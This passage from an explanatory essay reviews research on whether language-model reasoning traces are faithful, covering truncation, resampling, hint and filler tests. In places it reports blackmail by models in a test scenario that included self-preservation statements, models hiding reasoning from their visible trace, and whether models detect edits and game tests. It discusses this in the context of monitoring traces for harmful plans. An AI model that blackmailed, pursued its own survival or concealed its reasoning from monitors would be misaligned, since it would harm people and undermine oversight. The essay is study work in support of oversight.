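In maths, the contrast reverses. Resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on its context than one in a strategic decision. However, they also rated the size of each local effect from 0 to 5, and resampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Which edits had more effect therefore depends on the measure. The maths results matter for the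 older scores because the 2023 benchmarks were exam questions and word problems, which are more like these maths problems than like a blackmail plot.

### When a removed idea comes back

Even an on-policy edit can fail to remove an idea, because the model may write it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore compare two measures of a sentence's importance. For the simpler one, they resample the trace 100 times from the position of sentence *S*ᵢ and keep the runs in which the new sentence there, *T*ᵢ, has a different meaning. They then compare the final outcomes with those of runs that keep *S*ᵢ:

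importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*A*) ].

*A* is the outcome with the sentence in place, *A*′ is the outcome after resampling, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

To find out how persistent an idea is, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, the idea has come back, and they resample again from that point. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. The stricter measure of importance uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

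importance++(*S*ᵢ) = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ].

An invented example shows why the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 60% of runs that contain a certain planning sentence. After resampling, the plan returns in 80% of runs, and 60% of those still end in blackmail. Only 10% of the other runs, where the plan does not return, end in blackmail. The overall rate after resampling is 50%, so the simple measure compares 50% with 60% and gives about 0.02. The stricter measure uses only the runs without the plan, so it compares 10% with 60% and gives about 0.55.

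In the blackmail traces, every type of sentence looked about equally important on the simple measure. On the stricter one, sentences that form a plan stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. In a two-way choice near 50%, that is a shift of two to four percentage points. These statements were also the easiest to remove, and they stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements contributed little to the blackmail, but caution that a black-box test can't rule out a motive the model doesn't write down.

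The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. A trace that never mentions threatening Kyle can hardly end with the model threatening him, so removing every mention of the plan nearly removes the outcome by definition. As with the filters for correct answers, keeping only certain runs can create part of the effect. Self-preservation statements have no such built-in link to the outcome, and their effect was tiny even after this selection.

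The adding-mistakes test has the same weakness as the simple measure. After the change from 24% to 20%, the model may go back to 24% later in the trace, and an unchanged answer would then wrongly suggest that the text didn't matter.

### What resampling can't do

Resampling takes a lot of compute, which Macar and colleagues consider its main limitation. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of a 100-sentence trace produces 10,000 continuations. They average about half a trace in length, so the model generates as much text as in 5,000 complete traces, not counting any further rounds to measure resilience. Early answering on the same trace needs about 100 short answers.

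The method also needs questions on which the outcome varies. For an experiment on screening job applicants, Macar and colleagues chose the model Qwen3-8B because its answers varied a lot. They kept eight prompts on which it recommended an interview 46.3% of the time on average. If a model gives the same answer in 99 runs out of 100, replacing a sentence can rarely reveal an effect. High accuracy therefore makes effects hard to detect here too, and the results describe borderline cases better than easy ones.

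Some edits are impractical to make on-policy. If a model miswrites 24% as 20% once in a thousand attempts, experimenters would need about a thousand samples to get one mistake. They could collect mistakes with fewer samples on questions the model finds hard, but then they would be testing different questions. So resampling can't simply replace the adding-mistakes test on tasks the model does reliably.

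It is also unclear how much of the resampled sentences' larger effect comes from their being on-policy. In one trace, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled doubt that follows is "However, that's speculative." This makes clear which idea is weak, whereas a handwritten doubt used elsewhere, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," could refer to anything. The sorting by meaning is also loose, since the sentences about consequences include a resampled question about whether an email requires any action. Resampled sentences may therefore have a larger effect partly because their content is different or more specific.

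Macar and colleagues tried to address likelihood by having an AI agent write the inserted sentences with access to the model's word probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, which Macar and colleagues take as a sign that matching the model's distribution matters more than choosing likely words. But an agent could choose likely words and still write a vague sentence, so vagueness could still explain the smaller effect. A better comparison would use handwritten objections to the specific step in the trace, matched in content with the resampled ones.

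### Can models tell that someone edited their trace?

A model might also recognise an edit, realise that it is being tested and deliberately change its behaviour. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open reasoning models could recognise edits: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. They altered half of the traces and told the models about possible tampering.

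The models were only modestly better than chance at detecting edited traces, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. On most of the science and general exam questions, they couldn't reliably detect that half the trace was missing. Replacing the whole trace with another model's gave similar results. Without the warning, detection was no better than chance.

The models were best at detecting an edit when it was an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Once told that a trace contained an inserted step, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on the general exam questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. When Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence that was related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell below chance.

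Models were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. Napa and colleagues infer that the models notice oddities in reasoning generally and have no special knowledge of their own style. This can be consistent with the entropy results, because a model may not be able to report a difference in its own predictions. G. and Lindsey found that the internal mechanism Llama uses to report that someone else started its reply is different from the surprise signal that changes its entropy.

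The samples were too small to rule out a weak ability. The margin of error around 50% is about seven points with 200 exam questions and about 18 with the 30 competition problems. Napa and colleagues also couldn't test closed frontier models, which they suspect would do better, because outsiders can't write into those models' traces.

Their results ease the worry about deliberate behaviour, since a model is unlikely to be gaming a truncation test if it can't detect that half its trace is missing. Automatic reactions are still a worry, because a model can disregard an edit without identifying it.

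Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether models detected planted text and whether they resisted it. They asked models for simple preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and planted text arguing for the option the model didn't normally choose. A model detected the text if it said afterwards that someone else had written it, and resisted if it moved away from the planted choice. The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across models and types of edit.

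When the planted text was a piece of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in about 35% of cases and resisted it in 49%. It did both in about 24% of cases, somewhat more than the 17% expected if the two were unrelated. In 25% it resisted the text without detecting it, and in 11% it detected the text but still followed it.

Models in this experiment may have resisted planted text more because it went against their preferences than because they sensed it wasn't their own. They moved away from it far more often when it contradicted their usual choice than when it supported it. Having another model reword the planted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted. Similarly, a model that strongly favours one answer could return to it without noticing a planted mistake, and the adding-mistakes test would count the trace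 as ignored.

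## If the answer does not change, is the reasoning unfaithful?

Truncation and corruption tests count an unchanged answer against the trace. The inference behind this goes as follows:

1. The answer stayed the same after the edit.
2. So the model didn't need the text.
3. So the reasoning was post-hoc, because the model had already settled on its answer.
4. So the trace doesn't describe how the model reached the answer.

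Only the first statement is an observation, and each later one can be false even when the one before it is true. If another sentence contains the same information, a model may not need the deleted one. A model may also use text it could do without. Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still accurately describe how it got there. Lanham and colleagues accepted this last point, but some later work has treated an unchanged answer as proof that the reasoning was only for show.

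### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. Its trace adds 10% (8) and 5% (4) to get 12, then checks this by multiplying 80 by 0.15. If an experimenter deletes either calculation, the model can still take 12 from the other, so its answer doesn't change. But a model that can't work out the answer without writing would fail if both were deleted. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that either cause alone would have been enough to produce the result.

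One of the routes to the answer can also bypass the text. If the model copied 12 from the trace but could have worked it out internally, deleting the whole trace would leave the answer unchanged.

Reasoning models often repeat themselves, which gives them many routes to the same answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an 86-step trace by DeepSeek-R1 on a question about where the function log *x*² is defined. The first step answers the question by establishing that *x* can be anything except zero. The other 85 steps reach the same conclusion in about a dozen ways and discuss whether "log" means the natural logarithm. Deleting any one of these repetitions is unlikely to change the answer. A deleted idea can also reappear when the model rewrites the rest of a trace, which Macar and colleagues measure as resilience.

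Zhai and colleagues deleted single steps from correct traces by four reasoning models. The answer changed for 0.9% of 8,507 steps on competition maths problems and for 4.1% of 3,042 steps on the easier GSM8K word problems. They attribute this redundancy to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They distinguish between whether a model still needs a step and whether the step was useful when the model wrote it.

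These percentages alone don't show that the traces were redundant, because the models might have solved many of the problems without a trace. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only problems that a model solved with a trace but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without one. They cut each trace at the point where it first contained enough to reach the answer, and removed any sentence that gave the answer away by itself. They then deleted further steps one after another, accepting a deletion only if the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the remaining text was still fairly probable for that model.

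Across five models and two maths benchmarks, only 18% to 31% of the steps in these shortened traces were needed. Most steps were dispensable even on problems the models could rarely solve without a trace. However, the experimenters discarded traces that stopped working once the giveaway sentences were removed, which was 29% to 67% of them depending on the model and benchmark, so the result may overstate how redundant traces usually are.

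A step that looks significant but turns out to be removable isn't necessarily unfaithful, though Nikankin and colleagues suggest it is. It can accurately report a calculation that the model made, as the multiplication does in the 15% example. Their experiment does show that a model can depend heavily on a text while hardly depending on most of its sentences.

### Errors that the model corrects

An answer can also stay the same after an edit because the model read the planted error and rejected it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They sampled 300 traces with valid reasoning and a correct answer for each model on each of four sets of maths word problems. They changed a number in each trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that following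 the error would lead to a wrong answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had recovered.

Three annotators then read the recoveries. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value immediately after the wrong one. They counted it as unfaithful if the right value appeared later without explanation or after incoherent text. Nobody compared the text with the model's internal computation, so these labels describe only what the model wrote, and "open" and "silent" are clearer names.

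In one experiment, the planted number was too high by either 1 or 101. These are the results on GSM8K, as shares of all responses:

| Model | Size of error | Recovered (%) | Openly (%) | Silently (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79 | 51 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79 | 7 | 72 |

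All three models recovered more often from the larger error. In GPT-4, open recoveries became more common and silent ones less common, while in Claude all of the increase came from silent recoveries. Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. They also write that whatever made one kind more common made the other less common, but in Llama 3 both kinds became more common.

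The adding-mistakes test would count all these recoveries as signs that the model had ignored its reasoning. This is clearly wrong for GPT-4's open recoveries, because the model had to use the text to notice that a number was off, and it then wrote down the correction.

Silent recoveries are more worrying, because the trace goes from a wrong number to a right answer without explanation. The model must have used something that it didn't write down. But this gap is in the edited trace, where the experimenters inserted the wrong number. A silent recovery doesn't show that the original trace, which contained valid reasoning, was inaccurate.

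GPT-4 also recovered more often when the correct number appeared elsewhere. When the planted error replaced a number that had already appeared in the question or the trace, GPT-4 recovered in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the problem set. When the error was in a newly calculated number, it recovered in 74% to 79%. When the same wrong number appeared twice, the recovery rate fell to between 26% and 54%. The Huhulian edit changes a number given in the question, from 24% to 20%, so it is the kind of error GPT-4 corrected most often.

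When the experimenters replaced ten random non-numerical characters before the error, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, almost all of it silent. The typos contained no information about the answer, but they may have made the text look less trustworthy. Asking Claude to watch for mistakes raised its open recoveries from 3% to 16%, so whether a model mentions a correction depends partly on the prompt.

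### Writing out a finished proof

Suppose a mathematician works out a proof in her head and then writes it down. If someone destroys the pages, she will still believe the theorem. Her written proof is post-hoc, because she reached the conclusion before writing it, but it may set out exactly the steps she took.

A language model could do something similar on an easy question. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) describes such a trace as a transcript of earlier reasoning. Tests that edit a trace are meant to detect a causal chain from the question to the trace to the answer. In the transcript case, the same internal reasoning produces both the trace and the answer, so editing the trace doesn't change the answer even though the trace is accurate.

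Now suppose the mathematician had looked up the theorem in a book and made up a proof afterwards to satisfy a colleague. The pages could be identical, and destroying them would again change nothing. The experiment gives the same result whether the proof records her thinking or was made up afterwards.

How much an unchanged answer counts against a trace depends on how often it would occur in each case:

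odds of unfaithfulness after the test = odds before × P(unchanged | unfaithful) / P(unchanged | faithful).

Suppose on easy questions, the answer stays the same after an edit for 99% of unfaithful traces and 97% of faithful ones. If the two kinds are equally common, an unchanged answer raises the probability of unfaithfulness only from 50% to 50.5%. On harder questions, where the figures might be 80% and 20%, it would raise the probability to 80%. So an unchanged answer can be good evidence of unfaithfulness, but only where editing a faithful trace would usually change the answer. Researchers can't estimate how often edits to faithful traces change the answer without a set of traces they already know to be faithful.

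### Low step necessity in sixteen models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, meaning text that has no function in producing the answer. They split each trace into sentences and delete them one at a time. Step necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also show the model each sentence without the others, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the original answer in this way. Their overall score is

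step-level reasoning capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If a trace has six sentences, two of which are necessary and one of which is sufficient, it scores 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. Some of the results for classifying reviews as positive or negative and for GSM8K are as follows:

| Model | Reviews: necessity (%) | Reviews: sufficiency (%) | GSM8K: necessity (%) | GSM8K: sufficiency (%) |
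|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning genuine if necessity is above 20% and the trace raises accuracy by more than 20 points. They call it scaffolding if the trace helps that much but necessity is lower, and decoration if both figures are low. They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

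They recognise that a model with several routes to an answer would also have low step necessity, and they try to rule this out with a bound. If a model has *k* independent routes, each sufficient to reach the answer, then deleting one step disrupts at most 1/*k* of the routes. They infer that necessity is at most 1/*k*, so *k* ≤ 1/necessity. By their reasoning, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes to a simple positive or negative verdict, which they consider absurd.

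But their inequality only sets a maximum number of routes. It allows GPT-5.4 up to 1,000, so two would satisfy it. Disrupting one of two routes would change none of the answers, rather than half, because the other route still works. If 99.9% of the traces offered two separate routes and every step was essential in the rest, necessity would be 0.1%. The bound therefore doesn't rule out redundancy.

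The model always has at least one possible route to the answer outside the trace, because the prompt still includes the review or the maths problem. GPT-5.4 can presumably tell that "very, very slow" is negative without any written analysis. The sufficiency test also includes the review, so a sufficiency of 98% may mean only that the model can read it. This is again an indirect measure of accuracy, since a model that can answer correctly whatever text comes with the question has to score close to zero. The sentences left after a step is removed can also contain the answer. In the medical example that opens the paper, the last step gives the answer, so the model could copy it after any of the earlier steps is removed.

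Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K look clearly like redundancy. It got 2% of the problems right without a trace and 96% with one, but deleting a single step almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of its reasoning helps and the content doesn't, but single deletions can't show this because the remaining steps may contain the same information. Researchers could instead delete every sentence that contains a particular result, or give the model a well-structured trace from a different problem. If only structure mattered, the trace from the other problem would help just as much as the original.

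However, the figures are doubtful. Kimi supposedly solved 2% of the problems with no steps but recovered its answer 91% of the time from a single step. On reviews, it got 3% right without a trace, and 0% when the experimenters specified the output format more strictly. Random guessing would get about half of them right. Basu and Chakraborty take the zeros as proof that Kimi can't answer without reasoning, but it seems more likely that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the replies.

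The same problem may explain o4-mini's high score. Given a review and one reasoning step, the model matched its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, although guessing would match about half the time. Either it reversed nearly all of its verdicts or most of its replies were missing or unreadable. If the scoring counts unreadable replies as changed answers, those replies raise necessity and lower sufficiency, which makes the reasoning look genuine. A similar error occurred with Claude Opus on a news classification task. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracts the answers, its necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

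Necessity and sufficiency also add up to roughly 100% in most rows of the table, so the answer survived about as often when the model saw one step as when it saw all but one. MiniMax, which wrote about 12 steps per GSM8K problem, kept its answer 71.6% of the time after losing one step and 70.5% of the time with only one step left. If it was working from the text, eleven steps should usually have helped more than one. The scores may mostly reflect how reliably each model returns the same readable answer when asked again.

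Zhai and colleagues' results add to the doubt. On GSM8K, deleting a single step changed the answer 4.4% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 they tested, compared with 91.3% in the 32-billion-parameter version Basu and Chakraborty tested. The differences in model size and in the rules for splitting traces into steps seem unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

To distinguish a redundant step from a decorative one, a test must also weaken the other routes to the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. They score the step by averaging the two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer. If altering a step has no effect when the earlier steps are intact, but lowers confidence from 60% to 10% when they are altered, the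 step scores 0.25. It would have appeared unnecessary in a test that only deleted the step.

Even on this measure, about 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a maths benchmark scored 0.005 or less. But the experimenters ask for the answer immediately after the step they are testing. After the first line of a ten-line calculation, a model's confidence in the final answer may be almost zero whichever version of the line it is given. The line then scores close to zero, even if every later line depends on it.

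### When it matters that the text was not required

If a model gives the same answer with the entire trace removed, it didn't need the text to answer that question. A series of single deletions can't show this, because after each one the model can still use the rest of the trace. Where researchers have shown it, the result matters to anyone who relies on traces as a safeguard.

Someone who reads traces to catch harmful plans wants the model to be unable to make such a plan without writing it down. If the model can reach the same decision with no text, it can also leave the plan out, so a harmless-looking trace offers little reassurance, even if every trace so far has been accurate. In defence of monitoring, a commenter on the forum post *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful* places hope mainly in problems so hard that a model has to reason in writing, and experiments with easy hints provide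 little evidence about those.

nostalgebraist thinks that people dismiss traces too readily because of these experiments, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most people speak in Paris is. The machine then switches off and you have to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but a corruption test would count you as unfaithful. To pass, you would have to say something you know is false.

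The post also compares these tests with experiments that disable one component inside a network. Other components often make up for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Researchers treat this as a complication, not as evidence that the disabled component did nothing. nostalgebraist has since withdrawn the post's description of a different experiment, on biased prompts, but stands by its overall conclusions.

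The Paris example is a good reason not to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of dishonesty. But the speaker in that example didn't need the preceding words, which is what worries someone who relies on traces for monitoring. For harder problems, the post argues that a model can only carry out long sequences of dependent steps by passing intermediate results through the text, where people can read them. That argument applies to fewer problems now than in 2024, because models can solve much harder problems without visible working.

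A trace can be useful for monitoring without being complete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) accepts that people can't take everything in a trace at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggested that they might. This question depends on what a reader can learn from a model's unedited traces, and testing whether the model's answer changes after an edit doesn't measure that.

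## If the answer does change, is the reasoning faithful?

When editing a trace changes the answer, researchers often take this as a sign that the trace is faithful. The change suggests that the model used the text. It then seems natural to conclude that the steps in the text produced the answer, and that the trace therefore describes how the model reached it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a cautious version of this argument in 2023 when they compared prompting methods.

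A model can use a text that doesn't describe its reasoning. A driver following written directions will end up somewhere else if someone changes "left" to "right", but even directions that are correct at every turn don't explain why she is making the trip.

Even if changing the trace changes the answer, the reasoning may not be faithful. The model may follow text that has little to do with how it would have reasoned. The trace may help produce the answer but leave out something else that decided it. The model may have needed the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the words were. The wording may also carry information that a human reader can't see.

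### Following any text

Truncation and corruption tests measure how a model reads a trace, but the trace's faithfulness also depends on how the model wrote it. In the Huhulian example, the tested model used the planted 20% to reach 6%, so it evidently reads its working before it answers. This is little evidence of why it wrote the original steps, which it could have written to support an answer it already favoured.

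In the preference experiments by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 often followed planted reasoning for an option it didn't normally choose. Such reasoning can influence the answer even though it can't be a record of how the model normally forms its preferences.

A model can even depend on text without using its content. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave Qwen3-235B two maths word problems at once and had it write a trace for each. They rewarded it for solving the second problem and penalised it if the first trace contained anything relevant to the second. The trained model solved 96.5% of the second problems. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the original accuracy, so the model needed some text in that position but not the trace's content.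 The effect is small, but in a test that only deletes text, it would count as text dependence.

A stricter test would check whether the answer changes in the way the edit implies. If a model writes out its answer and gives 6% after the Huhulian edit, it has used the planted number. An unexplained switch from D to A could just be confusion. But even if a model always responds as the edit implies, this only shows that it follows its text.

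### A hint that works through the trace

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes that a trace leaves out. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that models often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In many later tests, researchers simply tell the model that a professor favours one of the answers.

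If a model adopts the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, the professor's hint might have changed the answer directly, making the trace irrelevant. Or the hint might have changed the reasoning in the trace, which then led to the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by moving traces into prompts without the hint.

They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU, each 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. On 40 questions, the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after every sentence, placed each partial trace after the question without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times.

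The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Since the prompt no longer contained the hint, the text itself must have pushed the model towards that answer. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think a hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

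Part of the increase comes from the design. Every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of a trace usually state the answer, so the curve had to end high. The rise over the earlier sentences is more informative, but a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might show a similar rise. The hint also may not have caused the answer in some of the chosen traces. If a hint raises the share of a wrong answer from 20% to 30%, about two thirds of the traces that reach it would be expected without the hint. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would provide a baseline.

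These problems affect how much the experiment shows about hints, but not its relevance to text dependence, because the traces clearly changed the answers and none of them mentioned the professor. In a truncation test, that influence would count as evidence that the traces are faithful.

Such an omission could matter a lot in hiring. Macar and colleagues also had a model assess the same CV under names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, but the names changed which sentences the model tended to write. Some of those sentences, such as a remark that a previous job was more senior, made a rejection more likely. Across eight CVs, a statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black women and White men to sentences in the trace. That figure may be too high, because it could include sentences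 that only announce the decision.

Suppose a model is more likely to call a candidate overqualified if the CV has one name rather than another. A rejected candidate could see in the trace that the model called her overqualified. That remark may be why she didn't get an interview, but she couldn't learn from the trace that her name had made the remark more likely.

### Failing one test and passing another

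Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have been too quick to call a trace unfaithful when it omits a hint that changed the answer. They gave three small models questions from OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They added a hint suggesting an answer, which was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares. The squares marked the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Almost no trace mentioned the metadata or the squares.

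They then ran two other tests on the failing traces. In the filler test, they replaced the entire trace with a single "..." and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. Their own benchmark of such tests had found one set of dots more reliable than a long row. In many settings, more than 20% of the failing traces passed, and 60% passed for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the squares. Many of that model's traces also passed the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues. On two larger models, up to 72% of the failing traces passed the filler test with the squares, but almost none passed with the metadata hint, except for one model on OpenBookQA.

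The results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. A hint test checks whether the trace mentions a known cause of the answer, while a filler test checks whether the answer depends on the trace. The traces in the transplant experiment would fail the hint test and could easily pass the filler test. Passing the filler test is good evidence that the trace affected the answer, but the trace may still omit something else that did.

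The language model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it identified only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. If these figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, so labeling every trace "no mention" would have matched the human labels about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

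### Sampling until a trace mentions the hint

If a trace leaves out the hint because it is a short summary, the model might mention it in another attempt. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. They then estimated the chance that at least one of *k* such traces would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* traces mention it,

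faithful@*k* = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*)/(*n* choose *k*).

With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. It barely rose with the metadata and squares hints. On StrategyQA, it rose somewhat with all three hints for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They argue that if models only mentioned hints at random, the chance should rise similarly for every type of hint.

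But faithful@*k* has to rise with *k* whenever any trace mentions the hint. If 5 out of 100 traces mention it, the score is 5% for one trace and about 59% for 16. If one in 1,000 does, the score for 16 traces is below 2%. Differences in how often traces mention the hint are therefore enough to produce both the steep and the flat curves, and the curves don't show why the other traces left it out.

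The judge's errors also accumulate across traces. The figures above imply that it wrongly found a mention in about 11% of the traces that had none. If these errors were independent, a set of 16 such traces would contain at least one 83% of the time, which is close to Gemma's score. The flat curves show that the judge doesn't make this many errors on every type of hint, but with the professor hint it could easily wrongly count a passing reference as a mention.

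The measure is also of limited use to someone relying on a trace, because they normally see only one. If 95 out of 100 traces leave out the reason for an answer, the other five don't make those 95 any more informative.

### Separating direct and indirect effects

Zaman and Srivastava have a more direct argument that traces matter even when they omit the hint. It uses causal mediation analysis, which divides an influence into a part that acts directly and a part that passes through something in between. Let *p*(*h*, *t*) be the probability of the hinted answer, where *h* is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and *t* is 1 if the model wrote the trace with the hint present. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

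direct effect = *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0)

indirect effect = *p*(0, 1) − *p*(0, 0).

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint and the original trace. If the hint is added but the trace stays the same, the probability rises to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. If the hint is left out but the model is given the trace it wrote with the hint, the probability is 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points.

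With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect for the squares. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's trace made the hinted answer less likely.

A positive indirect effect, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence that the traces aren't purely post-hoc, can also come from a post-hoc trace that states its conclusion. Suppose a model adopts the professor's answer immediately, invents an argument for it and ends with "so the answer is B". Moving that trace into a prompt without the hint would make B more likely, and so produce a positive indirect effect, because the model could copy the last line. The transplant experiment is less vulnerable to this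 problem because it measures the effect of each part of the trace before the conclusion.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Both sides of this dispute agree that a trace can't describe everything a model does. A language model runs many computations in parallel, and a readable text has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava infer that when a trace doesn't mention a hint, the omission may be a normal result of summarising. In their view, the hint test measures whether a model reports one particular influence, and researchers shouldn't treat it as a general measure of faithfulness.

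Barez and colleagues think that a faithful explanation has to be complete, meaning that it discloses all the causes relevant to the conclusion, though not every internal computation. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt includes the false claim that these add up to 32. The model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, so the trace leaves out the cause of the error.

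They also distinguish a causal chain of thought from a faithful one. A chain is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. They consider a causal chain better than one that has no influence on the answer, but say it may still be unfaithful, because the model may have relied on something it didn't write down.

The disagreement is partly about which omissions matter. A doctor's notes can leave out most of what she noticed about a patient without being dishonest. But if she chose a drug because its manufacturer was paying her, notes that listed only medical reasons would be misleading, even if she had considered each one. A hint that changed the answer is more like the payment. If the professor had favoured C, the model might well have argued for C, but someone reading its argument for B would have no reason to expect this.

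Barez and colleagues therefore have the better argument about decisive causes. But one missing cause doesn't make the rest of the trace false, and a trace that mentions the professor could omit other influences that nobody tested. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to measure faithfulness in degrees fits this well, because a trace can describe its steps accurately and still explain poorly why the model took them.

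Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be correct by the standards of logic or the relevant field. This part of their definition is less helpful, because a model that made an arithmetic error and recorded it accurately would count as unfaithful, even though its trace would show exactly what went wrong.

### Computation over meaningless text

Truncating a trace also gives the model less room to compute, so the answer could change even if the deleted words were useless. Lanham and colleagues seemed to have ruled this out in 2023, when they tested rows of dots and found no benefit from extra computation alone.

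*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that this wasn't a basic limit of the technology. A small model with 34 million parameters was trained to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 12, 34 and 64 qualify, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 4 both equal 10. The model learned to do this perfectly with a row of dots before the answer, but failed without the dots, even with five times as many training steps. Each dot can hold the sum of one pair of numbers, and the next layer of the network can check for a third number that completes it.

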